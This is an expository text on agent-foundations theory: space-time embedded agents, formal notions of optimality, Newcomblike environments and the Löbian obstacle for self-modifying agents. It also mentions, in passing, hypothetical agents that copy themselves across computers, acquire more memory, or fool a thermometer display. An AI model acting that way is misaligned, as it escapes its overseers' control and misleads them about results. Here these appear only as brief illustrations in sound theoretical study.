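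$$V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\Big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\Big],\qquad \pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1).$$

The space-time embedded definition needs no time limit, because $\rho$ already determines how much computation happens between one state and the next. On a slow processor, a program gets less done before the world changes. A program can also change its own speed, for example by controlling a robot that keeps the processor cool. Orseau and Ring count this as an advantage, since AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine can neither predict nor control effects on the device that computes them.

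### What the terms mean

The initial program $\pi_1$ is a string of bits that somebody writes into a part of the world. For $t>1$, $\pi_t$ is the state the environment has put that part in by step $t$, and $\Pi$ is the set of its possible states. In his interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau described the problem as finding the initial setting of the bits in a block of memory, on some computer or robot in a realistic environment, that leads to the best expected future.

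The probability $\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})$ covers everything that can affect those bits, including the laws of physics, the hardware, other agents and the program's own operation. Orseau and Ring suggest thinking of $\rho$ as a universal prior biased by all the knowledge people have or think relevant. It could also be a single accurate model of the world, although they consider that unrealistic.

The definition favours recognisable programs only if its prior is biased. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Save the princess* restates the framework as scoring a machine's initial states by their expected utility under a random process. The commenter points out that with an unbiased universal prior, one would have to write a program without knowing how the computer works, and proposes multiplying a history's weight by a factor $p$, between 0 and 1, for every transition that breaks the computer's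 specification. If $p$ is 0.01, three violations reduce the weight to a millionth of its original value. The best program can then rely on its hardware to some extent but still has to allow for failures and tampering.

The weights $\gamma_t$ work as before, but the utility function $u$ now takes the sequence of states $\pi_{1:t}$ as its input. Unrolling the recursion gives an expected sum,

$$V(\pi_1)=\mathbb{E}_\rho\Big[\sum_{t\ge2}\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})\Big].$$

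Leuenberger also writes the value as an expected sum, and simplifies it further by letting utility depend only on the current state. Fallenstein and Soares start the sum at $t=1$. Orseau and Ring's recursion starts at $t=2$, because $\pi_2$ is the first state the environment produces. The difference can matter because, with weights of $2^{-t}$, the state at $t=1$ would count as much as all later states together, so a program could get half of the available score just from how its programmers wrote it.

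### Why only the first program has a length limit

The set $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains the programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits. Orseau and Ring added this limit because the best initial program might otherwise be infinitely long. Suppose that each step uses one bit of fuel, that the initial program must contain all the fuel, and that utility is 1 at every step for which there is fuel. With weights of $2^{-t}$, a program with $n$ bits of fuel is worth $1/2-2^{-(n+1)}$, which is 1/4 for one bit, 3/8 for two and 7/16 for three. Each extra bit adds value, so no finite program is the best. Knowledge can have the same effect, since a longer program can always include one more fact or prepared response.

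Orseau and Ring describe $\tilde l$ as the number of bits the programmers are ready to use, and Hibbard reads it as the size of the initial hardware. Hibbard points out that the limit is unnecessary in a finite environment, because there are only finitely many possible initial states and one of them must be at least as good as all the others.

The bounded agent had to stay within $\tilde l$ bits at every step, but here the limit applies only to $\pi_1$. The environment $\rho$ determines the length of every later state. For example, a program may copy itself onto other computers, persuade people to buy it more memory, or lose half its memory in a fire.

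### A world with two bits

The definition can be worked out by hand for a world with only two bits, a heart and a shield. Utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards, and $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$. A broken heart stays broken. An intact heart always survives if there is a shield, and otherwise survives each step with probability 1/2. The shield bit never changes.

If $\tilde l=2$, the programmers can set both bits. An intact heart with a shield earns the full weight of every step from $t=2$ onwards:

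$$\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{16}+\dots=\tfrac12.$$

Without a shield, the heart is still intact at step $t$ with probability $2^{-(t-1)}$, so the value is

$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}\cdot\tfrac18+\dots=\tfrac16.$$

Starting with a broken heart is worth 0. The optimal initial program therefore sets both bits to 1.

If $\tilde l=1$, the programmers can set only the heart bit. Suppose a fair coin sets the shield. Their best choice is to start with an intact heart, which is worth 1/3, the average of 1/2 and 1/6. The coin and the shield are now part of the surroundings, and $\rho$ must account for them.

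This case also shows why $\rho$ depends on the whole sequence of states. If $\pi_t$ is only the heart bit, the heart survives the first step with probability 3/4. A heart that has survived once is more likely to have a shield, so its probability of surviving the next step rises to 5/6, and after that to 9/10. The current state is an intact heart every time, but the history contains information about the hidden shield.

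The best "agent" in this world is a pair of ones that stay unchanged and compute nothing. Agents are judged only by the utility they lead to, and intelligence would not increase it here. Some people told Orseau that the framework was too general and lost the essence of agency, which is dealing with inputs and outputs. He replied that an input–output framework also allows stones, since one can define a stone as an agent that ignores its inputs and always outputs the same value.

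Computation becomes worthwhile if we change the example slightly so that the shield covers only the left or the right side, a fair coin decides which side each attack comes from, and a warning bit shows that side in advance. A shield that never moves stops half the attacks, so the heart is again worth 1/6. A program that copies the warning into the shield's position before every attack protects the heart completely and is worth 1/2. If the copying rule takes 20 bits and $\tilde l$ is only 10, the programmers cannot use it.

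A program's value also depends on how fast the world runs it. Suppose the world is too slow to carry out the copying rule at every step, and does so only for the attacks at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on. The heart is then safe at even steps and survives each odd step with probability 1/2. The program is still the same string of bits, but this change in $\rho$ alone lowers its value from 1/2 to 5/14, or about 0.36.

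### The agent as a tape

Orseau and Ring describe two ways an environment could compute its agent. In the first, the environment is a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which is for the agent. At each step, a Turing machine reads the symbols under its heads, looks up the matching rule in a fixed table, writes new symbols and moves the heads. The programmers write $\pi_1$ on the agent's tape before the machine starts.

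The machine uses the agent's tape like any other working tape. The agent has no special interface or outside computer, and the reading and writing heads need not move in step. The bits on the tape act as a program only if the machine's rules make other events depend on them. If the rules never read the tape, no initial program can affect the rest of the world. More agents can be included by adding more tapes, and each agent is then part of the others' environment.

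In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe the agent in this model as only a collection of bits on the environment machine's tape, though they doubt that a model with so few assumptions makes a useful theory of intelligence. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) similarly models the agent as an automaton inside the state space of an environment that simulates it. The size of this automaton's internal state permanently limits what it can do, whereas Orseau and Ring's agent may grow after the first step.

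### A heart in the Game of Life

The second picture is a cellular automaton, such as John Conway's Game of Life. The world is a grid of square cells, each either live or dead. A live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. The initial program is a pattern of live and dead cells in a square with sides of $\sqrt{\tilde l}$ cells, so it contains $\tilde l$ bits. The surrounding cells may be in any state, and there may be infinitely many of them.

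Orseau and Ring give this agent a heart too, a pattern somewhere inside the square. Utility is 1 while the pattern persists and 0 otherwise. The danger comes from gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid and can destroy the heart if they hit it.

Here too, how much the agent must compute depends on its surroundings. Suppose the heart is a two-by-two block of live cells, which never changes if nothing touches it. On an otherwise empty grid, the block alone is optimal. If gliders always arrive along the same diagonal, a static defence may be enough, such as an eater, a well-known pattern of seven live cells that absorbs a glider and then recovers its shape. It is worth using cells to detect gliders and respond to them only when the attacks vary. Orseau and Ring say that the agent may then have to learn about its environment and react in sophisticated ways, provided that $\tilde l$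 is large enough, but they don't construct a pattern that does this.

They also say that the optimal program maximises the expected number of steps the heart survives, but this is not quite right, because their formula gives the steps different weights. With weights of $2^{-t}$, a heart that is certain to survive for ten steps and then certain to die has a value of 0.49951. One with a 1-in-1,000 risk of dying at the first step, and no risk after that, has a value of 0.49950. The formula therefore ranks the first heart higher, although the second would almost certainly last for ever. A horizon function that put enough weight on later steps would reverse the order.

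The utility and horizon functions determine which pattern is optimal, but the pattern need not contain them. For example, a pattern that shoots down gliders may contain no description of its heart and nothing that represents survival as a goal. The fully modifiable agent of 2011, by contrast, had its utility function written into its code.

### A window on the world

The square's border matters only at the start, because in Life the cells along the edge affect their neighbours at the first step, and after ten steps their influence can reach ten cells in every direction. The heart may also drift out of the original square. Orseau and Ring therefore warn that the symbol $\pi_t$ can be misleading after the start. It is better understood as a window onto the part of the environment that determines the agent's score. One can define $\rho$ so that the window covers the entire grid, while $\pi_1$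 still has only $\tilde l$ bits. The utility function could then track the heart wherever it goes, or increase with the number of live cells in the whole grid.

The choice of window matters because the utility function can use only what $\rho$ outputs. In the room-warming task, a window that covers only the thermometer's display brings back the delusion box problem, since one of the best initial programs may write "21" on the display. If the window includes the room, the utility function can depend on the room's actual temperature. Hibbard's model-based utility functions use a model the agent has learned, whereas here the programmers must supply the model, $\rho$, and specify which of its bits represent the room's temperature.

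With a window in place of a body, it is unclear what the agent is. Orseau and Ring ask whether its identity lies in $\pi_1$, in the utility function or in the horizon function, where the boundary between agent and environment runs, and what it means for the agent to live or die. They don't answer these questions, but the value formula works without an answer because the score depends only on what happens inside the window. In the interview, Orseau asked how anyone could identify an intelligent program as a single entity if it copies itself and splits into parts on many computers and robots.

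### Who makes the choice

AIXI's formula has a maximum at every step, while the space-time embedded definition has only one, over $\pi_1$, followed only by probabilities. Orseau and Ring conclude that the agent's choices result from computations the environment performs on its bits, and that only the processes that determine the initial program, such as its programmers, make genuine choices.

A chess program that compares two moves and plays the better one makes a choice in the everyday sense, but $\pi_1$ and the environment had already determined how it would compare them. The definition therefore credits the initial program for leading to a good choice at step 50, just as it would credit a program for starting out with a shield, and gives no separate credit for the choice itself.

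Orseau and Ring note that the programmers are also part of the environment. The program they write depends on earlier states of the world, so the agent ultimately results from the environment's initial conditions. The definition avoids this complication by starting once the program is in place. It assigns probabilities to $\pi_2$ and everything after it, but treats $\pi_1$ as a free choice.

Orseau and Ring also ask which environments are most likely to have produced a given set of bits that implements an intelligent agent. This question cannot be formulated in the standard framework, because the agent there exists from the first step. Orseau and Ring do not try to answer it, but refer to their work on the probability of a memory state.

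## What "optimal" can mean for an embedded agent

Orseau and Ring's final equation selects the initial program with the highest expected value under $\rho$. The theory of standard agents uses several other notions of optimality as well, and embedding affects them differently:

| Notion | What it requires | Agent outside the environment | Agent inside the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | No policy has a higher average value over all environments, weighted by the prior | AIXI has it by definition | At least one program of at most $\tilde l$ bits has it |
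| Pareto optimality | No other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one | Every policy has it | Every program has it |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | In every environment, the gap between the policy's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero | No deterministic policy has it, but a random one can | No program that keeps its code has it |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | In every environment, the average of that gap over time shrinks to zero | Some policies have it, depending on the discount | No program that keeps its code has it |
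| Bounded optimality | No other program for the same machine does better on average | At least one program has it if the machine's memory is finite | The same as highest expected value, since the machine is part of the environment |
| Asymptotic bounded optimality | On a machine faster by some constant factor, the program matches the best program for the original machine on all sufficiently hard problems | Weaker than bounded optimality and possibly easier to achieve | No clear meaning |

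### Every program is best under some prior

Hutter wrote in 2012 that AIXI could be called the most intelligent agent because it gets the highest Legg–Hutter score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how much this depends on the prior.

They start with any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and an ordinary universal prior $\xi$. They then define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows the policy, and gives reward 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Mixing the two gives a new prior:

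$$\xi' := \tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

This prior is still universal, because it gives every computable environment a positive weight. An agent that follows the policy sees the same things whether $\nu$ or $\xi$ is right, so the share of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Departing from the policy is therefore worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, AIXI does nothing as long as it expects doing nothing to be worth more than 0.01.

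Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It can make AIXI stick to a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, although random guessing would get half of them right. The same construction can make AIXI score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score uses a different universal machine from AIXI's own, and can make "do nothing" score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The two machines can be similar in one respect, since with $\varepsilon=0.01$ the rigged machine needs only seven extra bits to run the original machine's programs.

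The embedded definition has the same weakness, and the proof is even simpler because the environment can read $\pi_1$. For any program $p$ of at most $\tilde l$ bits, let $\rho$ give probability $1-\varepsilon$ to a world where utility is always 1 if $\pi_1=p$ and always 0 otherwise. If the weights $\gamma_t$ sum to 1 from $t=2$ onwards, $p$ is worth at least $1-\varepsilon$ and every other program at most $\varepsilon$. So even a program that crashes immediately is optimal under some prior. Orseau and Ring advise biasing $\rho$ with human knowledge, which would rule out such a world in practice, but the selected program is then only as good as that knowledge.

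Embedding also creates a problem for AIXI's prior, which covers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI itself is not computable in that sense. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, a world containing a second AIXI therefore falls outside the class the first one considers.

### Pareto optimality excludes nothing

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* treats Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent and reports that AIXI meets it. Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy meets it too. Suppose some policy failed the condition, so that a second policy did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then act differently after some history. But some environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's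 action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The first policy does better there, which contradicts the assumption.

For an embedded program, an environment that rewards only that program's exact string of bits likewise prevents any rival from dominating it, even one that differs only in a comment. Every standard agent already satisfied the condition, so embedding does not weaken it further.

### Doing well in the long run

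Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked for less than good performance from the start. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment $\mu$ of a class,

$$V^*_\mu(ao_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(ao_{<t})\to 0 ,$$

where $V^*_\mu$ is the value of the best policy from the present history onwards. Both values are divided by the total weight of the remaining steps, since otherwise they would all shrink to zero. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average gap over time go to zero, so the agent can make infinitely many mistakes if they become rare enough.

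No deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, at least for computable discounts. Suppose "up" always earns 1/2 and "down" always earns 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually stop playing long runs of down. In a second environment, the rewards are the same until a long enough run of downs after some late step makes a reward of 1 available forever. The policy never plays such a run, so it receives the same rewards in both environments and misses the higher one. Lattimore and Hutter also found a discount, $\gamma_k=1/(k(k+1))$, for which no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

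Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, found a random policy, Inq, that is strongly asymptotically optimal. Leike and Hutter had listed this as impossible, but the proof covered only deterministic policies. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. A random policy can let its probability of exploring fall to zero and still explore infinitely often, for example by exploring with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq's value approaches the best possible value with probability 1 in every computable environment, provided the agent doesn't become ever more farsighted.

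Even a strongly asymptotically optimal agent can do badly, because the criterion compares it only with what is still possible. An agent that enters a trap where the reward is 0 forever counts as optimal from then on because, as *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) notes, the best policy from inside the trap does just as badly. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) had already identified traps as the main obstacle to learning and looked for classes of environments in which a single policy can do as well as possible in every member. According to Leike and Hutter, the weakly asymptotically optimal agent BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, which is a serious problem for an agent that can lose its code.

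### An environment that punishes one program

Orseau and Ring state, without giving a proof, that when the environment contains the agent's code, no reinforcement-learning agent is asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. For every program $p$ there is an environment $q_{\bar p}$ with the rewards

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the agent's program is } p,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad\text{for all } t.$$

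The environment $q_{\bar p}$ stores a copy of $p$ and compares it bit by bit with the agent's initial program. Since $p$ is finite, the comparison ends, and the environment then gives a reward at every step: 0 if the initial program is $p$, and 1 if it is any other program, however intelligent or stupid. This makes $q_{\bar p}$ computable, so a universal prior gives it some weight.

If we add to $p$ one bit that it never reads, the resulting program $p'$ acts exactly as $p$ would in every situation. But $p'$ is a different string, so $q_{\bar p}$ gives it reward 1 at every step. The score here therefore depends on the agent's code as well as its behaviour, whereas in the standard model two agents that always act alike get the same score in every environment.

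The idle bit gives no general protection, because $q_{\bar p'}$ punishes $p'$ and rewards $p$. An environment could also punish both by ignoring the last bit. But it could not in general punish exactly the programs that behave like $p$, because no algorithm can always determine from two programs' code whether they behave alike.

Even without embedding, an environment can punish a particular policy. Lattimore and Hutter describe one that never sees the agent's code but runs a copy of its policy and gives reward 1 only for actions that the policy would not take. The policy therefore always earns 0, with or without an idle bit. This works only against a policy that the environment can compute and predict, which excludes AIXI and Inq. The code-reading environment $q_{\bar p}$ can punish both because it compares code as text without running it, as long as an outside machine runs the agents from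 finite descriptions.

Orseau and Ring's conclusion, taken literally, was also true of standard agents. Suppose that in one environment a first action of "up" leads to reward 1 forever and "down" to reward 0 forever, while in another the rewards are reversed. Every agent does worse than some other agent in at least one of the two. Under asymptotic optimality, falling into such traps does not count against an agent, and neither does $p$'s failure in $q_{\bar p}$, because after the start $p$ cannot change what its initial code was.

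An environment that checks the code running now defeats asymptotic optimality as well. Replacing $p$ with any other program would then earn 1 at every later step, so $p$ falls short by 1 forever if it keeps its code. Inq fails here despite its random actions, because its code stays the same. A program that flips its own idle bit would escape this environment, but not one that punished both versions. Embedding thus lets an environment punish an agent for its code, and the agent can't avoid this by acting differently unless its actions change that code.

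It isn't clear how to state asymptotic optimality in the space-time embedded model. The definition compares the agent with the best policy from the present step onwards, but after $\pi_1$ there is no further choice of policy.

### Environments that respond to a policy

Later work has mostly studied environments that respond to how an agent would behave, regardless of its code. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) lets the environment simulate the agent, but requires the environment to treat all programs for the same policy alike, so an idle bit in the code makes no difference. Yet two agents that never act differently in practice can still get different scores, because the environment can simulate what each would do after a history containing an action that agent would never take.

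In one of Alexander and colleagues' environments, a quarter of the rooms contain a button. The agent earns 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for leaving it alone. In a room without a button, the agent loses 1 if it would have pushed one and earns 1 if it would not. Always pushing gives an average of −0.5 per turn and never pushing gives +0.5, although pushing is the better action whenever a button is present. Four standard learning algorithms, each run for 100,000 steps, had average rewards between −0.50 and −0.24.

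Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, explain why such learners can fail. One of their examples is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, transparent box behind. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability $p$, doing so earns $10p$ on average, while taking both boxes earns $5+10p$. Taking both is always better by 5 for a fixed policy. But the policy as a whole earns

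$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(5+10p)=5+5p,$$

which is highest at $p=1$. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner has accurate estimates of action values in the limit and ends up choosing the actions with the highest values, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions are all best given that the agent follows that policy. The only ratifiable policy here is to take both boxes, which earns 5 instead of 10. Orseau and Ring's definition compares whole programs, so it would select one that takes only the opaque box.

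Bell and colleagues show that a best policy always exists in these environments if the environment's response changes continuously with the policy, but may not exist if the response can jump. For example, the environment with two memory states that defeats deterministic agents has no best policy because of such a jump.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements an agent that plans for the worst case among several probability distributions, and tests it on small Newcomb-like problems. These problems have no changing states, so they are far simpler than a world that can rewrite the agent.

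### Bounded optimality without a separate machine

Bounded optimality survives embedding best because it already compares whole programs. Orseau and Ring's definition in effect moves the machine into $\rho$.

Asymptotic bounded optimality is harder to carry over to embedded agents. Russell and Subramanian introduced it in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* because they thought it might be more robust and tractable than strict bounded optimality. It ignores constant factors in speed, much as computer scientists do when comparing algorithms. For example, a program qualifies if, on a machine ten times as fast, it matches the best program for the original machine on all sufficiently hard problems.

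For an embedded program, a faster machine means a different environment, and in the moving-shield example such a change alone altered the program's value. A faster computer might also overheat or attract thieves. One could define a series of environments with faster and faster computers, but would have to decide what else changes with the speed.

### The best program of limited length

The space-time embedded definition always has a solution for a given $\rho$, $u$ and $\gamma$, because the length limit leaves only finitely many programs to compare, each with a bounded value. This is true even if the environment reads the code, because programs are compared by their average value under $\rho$, and the solution doesn't have to be the best in every environment.

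Finding the best program is uncomputable in general, even if $\rho$ is computable. If a method $F$ could find the best program for any computable world, we could build a world with $\tilde l=1$ that runs $F$ on its own description. (A standard programming trick lets a program contain its own description.) Utility in this world is 0 until $F$ outputs a program. From then on, if $F$ output "1", utility is 1 only if the initial program was "0", and if $F$ output anything else, utility is 1 only if the initial program was "1". So $F$ either outputs the wrong program or never outputs one.

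Choosing the wrong program may lose very little value. If $F$ answers at step $n$ and the weights are $2^{-t}$, the loss is at most $2^{-n}$. When $\rho$, $u$ and $\gamma$ are all computable, one can estimate every program's value to any accuracy by ignoring the distant future, and so find a program that is nearly best. Even this fails with a universal prior, because the estimates converge but there is no way to tell how close they are.

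The best program may not learn. Suppose $\rho$ gives probability 90% to a world where only the left button gives reward and 10% to one where only the right button does. If $\tilde l$ allows only a fixed choice, the best program presses left forever, even if it never gets a reward. If $\tilde l$ also allows a rule that switches buttons after a failure, the best program learns which button gives reward. It learns only because learning increases expected reward under $\rho$ and the rule fits within $\tilde l$.

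Choosing the initial program at random can't improve on the best one. If the programmers install program $\pi$ with probability $\lambda_\pi$, their expected value is

$$\sum_{\pi\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}\lambda_\pi V(\pi)\ \le\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi),$$

since an average can't exceed the largest number in it. This assumes that the environment responds only to the program they install and not to the probabilities they used. Random actions helped the agents with modifiable memory because those agents could draw new random numbers at every step from a source outside the environment.

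An embedded program can still benefit from randomness, but the randomness has to come from its environment. In the Death in Damascus problem, which Bell and colleagues discuss, Death predicts whether the agent will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and waits for it there. Suppose Death reads the agent's program, surviving is worth 10, and dying is worth 0. A program that always stays is worth 0, and so is one that always flees. Tossing a coin to choose between them before installation is also worth 0, because Death reads whichever program the programmers install. A pseudo-random generator doesn't help either if Death can read its seed. But a program that uses a Geiger counter at the last moment to choose between staying and fleeing with equal probability is worth 5, as long as Death can't predict the counter, because the agent survives half the time.

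## Problems of self-reference when an embedded agent chooses its successor

Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded definition ranks initial programs by the future each leads to under $\rho$. The people who apply it do so from outside, since they are not among the programs they rank. Fallenstein and Soares pointed out in 2014 that a self-improving program has the same task when it chooses its next version. But that program is inside the world, and it has to judge a successor that will use the same kind of reasoning to judge its own successors.

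Unlike AIXI, an embedded agent has to predict what its later versions will do, as it does the rest of the environment. This lets it compare a radical redesign, such as spreading itself over many computers, on equal terms with leaving its code unchanged. But a formal system can prove only limited things about its own reliability, and attempts to strengthen it easily make it inconsistent.

### The suggester and the verifier

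Fallenstein and Soares reduced the setting to a single decision, in which the agent makes one observation $o$ and takes one action $a$, each from a finite set. The action includes the agent's next internal state, so keeping the same code is also a choice of successor. A function $EU(o,a)$, with values between 0 and 1, gives the expected utility of each action and contains essentially everything the agent believes about the world. The agent needs only a definition of this function in the language of set theory, so that it can prove things about the function without having to compute it.

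The agent has a fallback policy $\pi_{fb}$, which specifies a default action for every observation, such as "do nothing". It also has a suggester, an intelligent program that looks for something better but that nobody fully trusts. Along with its action, the suggester has to deliver a formal proof of

$$EU(o,a)\ \ge\ EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o))$$

in a theory $T$, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The agent checks the proof, which is a mechanical task, and takes the action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the fallback action. If every theorem of $T$ is true, the agent's expected utility is at least that of its fallback policy, however incompetent or malicious the suggester may be.

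### Approving a successor of the same design

Suppose the suggester proposes an action $a$ that installs a new policy $\pi'$, which is again a suggester and a verifier, with its own fallback policy $\pi'_{fb}$ and its own theory $T'$. The new agent will make observation $o'$ with probability $P'(o')$. With probability $P'(*)$ the boundary between agent and environment breaks down first, for example because somebody damages the processor, and the expected utility is then $EU'_*$. The value of the rewrite is

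$$EU(o,a)=P'(*)\,EU'_*+\sum_{o'}P'(o')\,EU'(o',\pi'(o')).$$

Suppose the old agent's fallback action is worth 0.6. After the rewrite, the boundary breaks with probability 0.1, in which case the utility is 0.2. Otherwise the new agent sees a red or a green light, with probability 0.45 each, and its fallback action is worth 0.7 after red and 0.6 after green. If the new agent always used its fallback, the rewrite would be worth 0.02 + 0.315 + 0.27 = 0.605. The old agent can prove by arithmetic that this is more than 0.6.

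But the new agent may act on a suggestion instead of using its fallback, so the old agent also has to prove that this can do no harm. The proof goes as follows:

1. The new agent's code shows that, after each observation, it either takes its fallback action or takes an action for which it has a valid proof in $T'$ that the action is at least as good.
2. If it takes the fallback action, there is nothing to prove.
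3. If it takes another action, a proof in $T'$ exists that this action is at least as good. Therefore the action really is at least as good.
4. So the rewrite is worth at least 0.605, which is more than 0.6, and the old agent can approve it.

Step 3 needs trust in the successor's proofs. Write $\Box_{T'}\varphi$ for "$T'$ proves $\varphi$". The old agent can take the step only if, for every property $\varphi$,

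$$T\ \vdash\ \forall n:\ \Box_{T'}\varphi(n)\rightarrow\varphi(n).$$

The agent's builders take this step because they believe the theorems of ZFC, but the agent has to take it inside $T$.

In a model this small, the agent could avoid having to trust its successor by running the new agent on both lights and copying any proofs that the new suggester finds. If $T'=T$, these are already proofs in $T$. But the old agent would then do all of its successor's thinking in advance, which is impossible if the successor is meant to be faster or cleverer. And if every version did this with an identical copy of itself, the simulation would never end. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, therefore ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. This reasoning has to be abstract, as in steps 1 to 4.

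### Löb's theorem

The natural choice is $T'=T$, so that the agent keeps its theory when it rewrites itself. If $\varphi$ is the statement 0 = 1, the trust condition becomes "if $T$ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which means that $T$ is consistent. A theory that fully trusts itself therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can do that, so a theory that fully trusts itself is inconsistent. It then proves every statement, including that wrecking the laboratory is at least as good as doing nothing.

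Trusting $T$ only about certain statements doesn't help. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that if $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true", then $T$ already proves $P$. The proof adds the axiom "$P$ is false" to $T$. The enlarged theory proves that $T$ does not prove $P$, since otherwise $P$ would be true. It can then prove that adding "$P$ is false" to $T$ causes no contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. That can happen only if $T$ proves $P$.

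Suppose the agent trusts $T$ only when it compares actions with the new fallback. By Löb's theorem, $T$ then already proves that every action is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy.

So if the agent's theory includes full trust in itself, its proofs are worthless. If it uses plain ZFC for itself and its successor, step 3 fails, and the agent can't use the argument to approve even an obviously safe rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares call this dilemma the Löbian obstacle, a term from a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff.

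Similar limits apply outside classical proof theory. *Löb's Theorem*, a paper that treats proofs as programs, uses the theorem to show that certain programming languages in which every program halts cannot express their own interpreter. Critch (2016) proved a version for agents that search only for proofs of limited length, so limiting the search does not by itself avoid the problem. Critch also used the theorem to show how programs can cooperate without depending on the details of each other's code.

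### The agent that never presses the button

Full trust can also lead to a bad decision through reasoning that looks sensible. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and be in exactly the same situation at the next step. Pressing is worth 1 and is also the fallback action. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's next decision is worth.

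The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. Because it trusts its proofs, it concludes that the outcome is as good as pressing now in either case, so it can wait. This repeats steps 1 to 4, with the agent as its own successor. The same reasoning leads to the same decision at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

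The equations are consistent with this mistake. If every version of the agent waits, the value of waiting equals the value of waiting at the next step, which is the same quantity. Any number satisfies that equation, including 1, although the true value is 0 because no version ever presses the button.

An agent that uses plain ZFC can't complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button instead. In this sense, the Löbian obstacle protects the agent from the paradox, and a way around the obstacle could remove that protection.

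The paradox has also appeared in systems that use probabilities instead of proofs. Fallenstein found it, in almost the same form, in a probabilistic logic that Paul Christiano and colleagues had designed to avoid the obstacle. The Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* found it again for agents with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose the oracle gave a probability below 1 that agent 5 or a later agent presses the button. The probability for agent 6 or a later agent would then also be below 1, so agent 5 would press the button, and the oracle's answer would be wrong. The oracle must therefore answer 1 for every agent. Given that answer, each agent may leave the button for the next agent to press, so it is consistent for none of them to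 press it.

### Chains of theories

Since $T$ can't prove that whatever it proves is true, the agent could give its successor a different theory. The simplest way is to use a sequence of theories. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$. After seven rewrites, the agent uses $T_0$ and can't justify another rewrite this way. All these theories are consistent if a certain large infinite set (a strongly inaccessible cardinal) exists, which is a common assumption in set theory. The programmers could start at $T_{1000}$, but the agent would still have to use a weaker theory after every rewrite.

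An infinite chain of theories would avoid this limit if each theory trusted the next. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed one in which every theory is consistent and fully trusts its successor, but some of its theorems are false. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* credits Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong with a theorem showing that such false theorems are unavoidable. If every theory in an infinite chain extends Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, and proves that everything the next theory proves is true, then all the theories have only nonstandard models. These models contain additional "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). In such a model, "somebody presses the button at step $n$" can hold for one of the additional numbers even though nobody presses it at any ordinary step.

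The remaining option is an infinite chain with less trust. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, described one that Fallenstein and Christiano had worked out at a workshop in December 2013:

$$T_n := \mathrm{PA}+\big[\psi(n)\rightarrow \mathrm{Con}(T_{n+1})\big].$$

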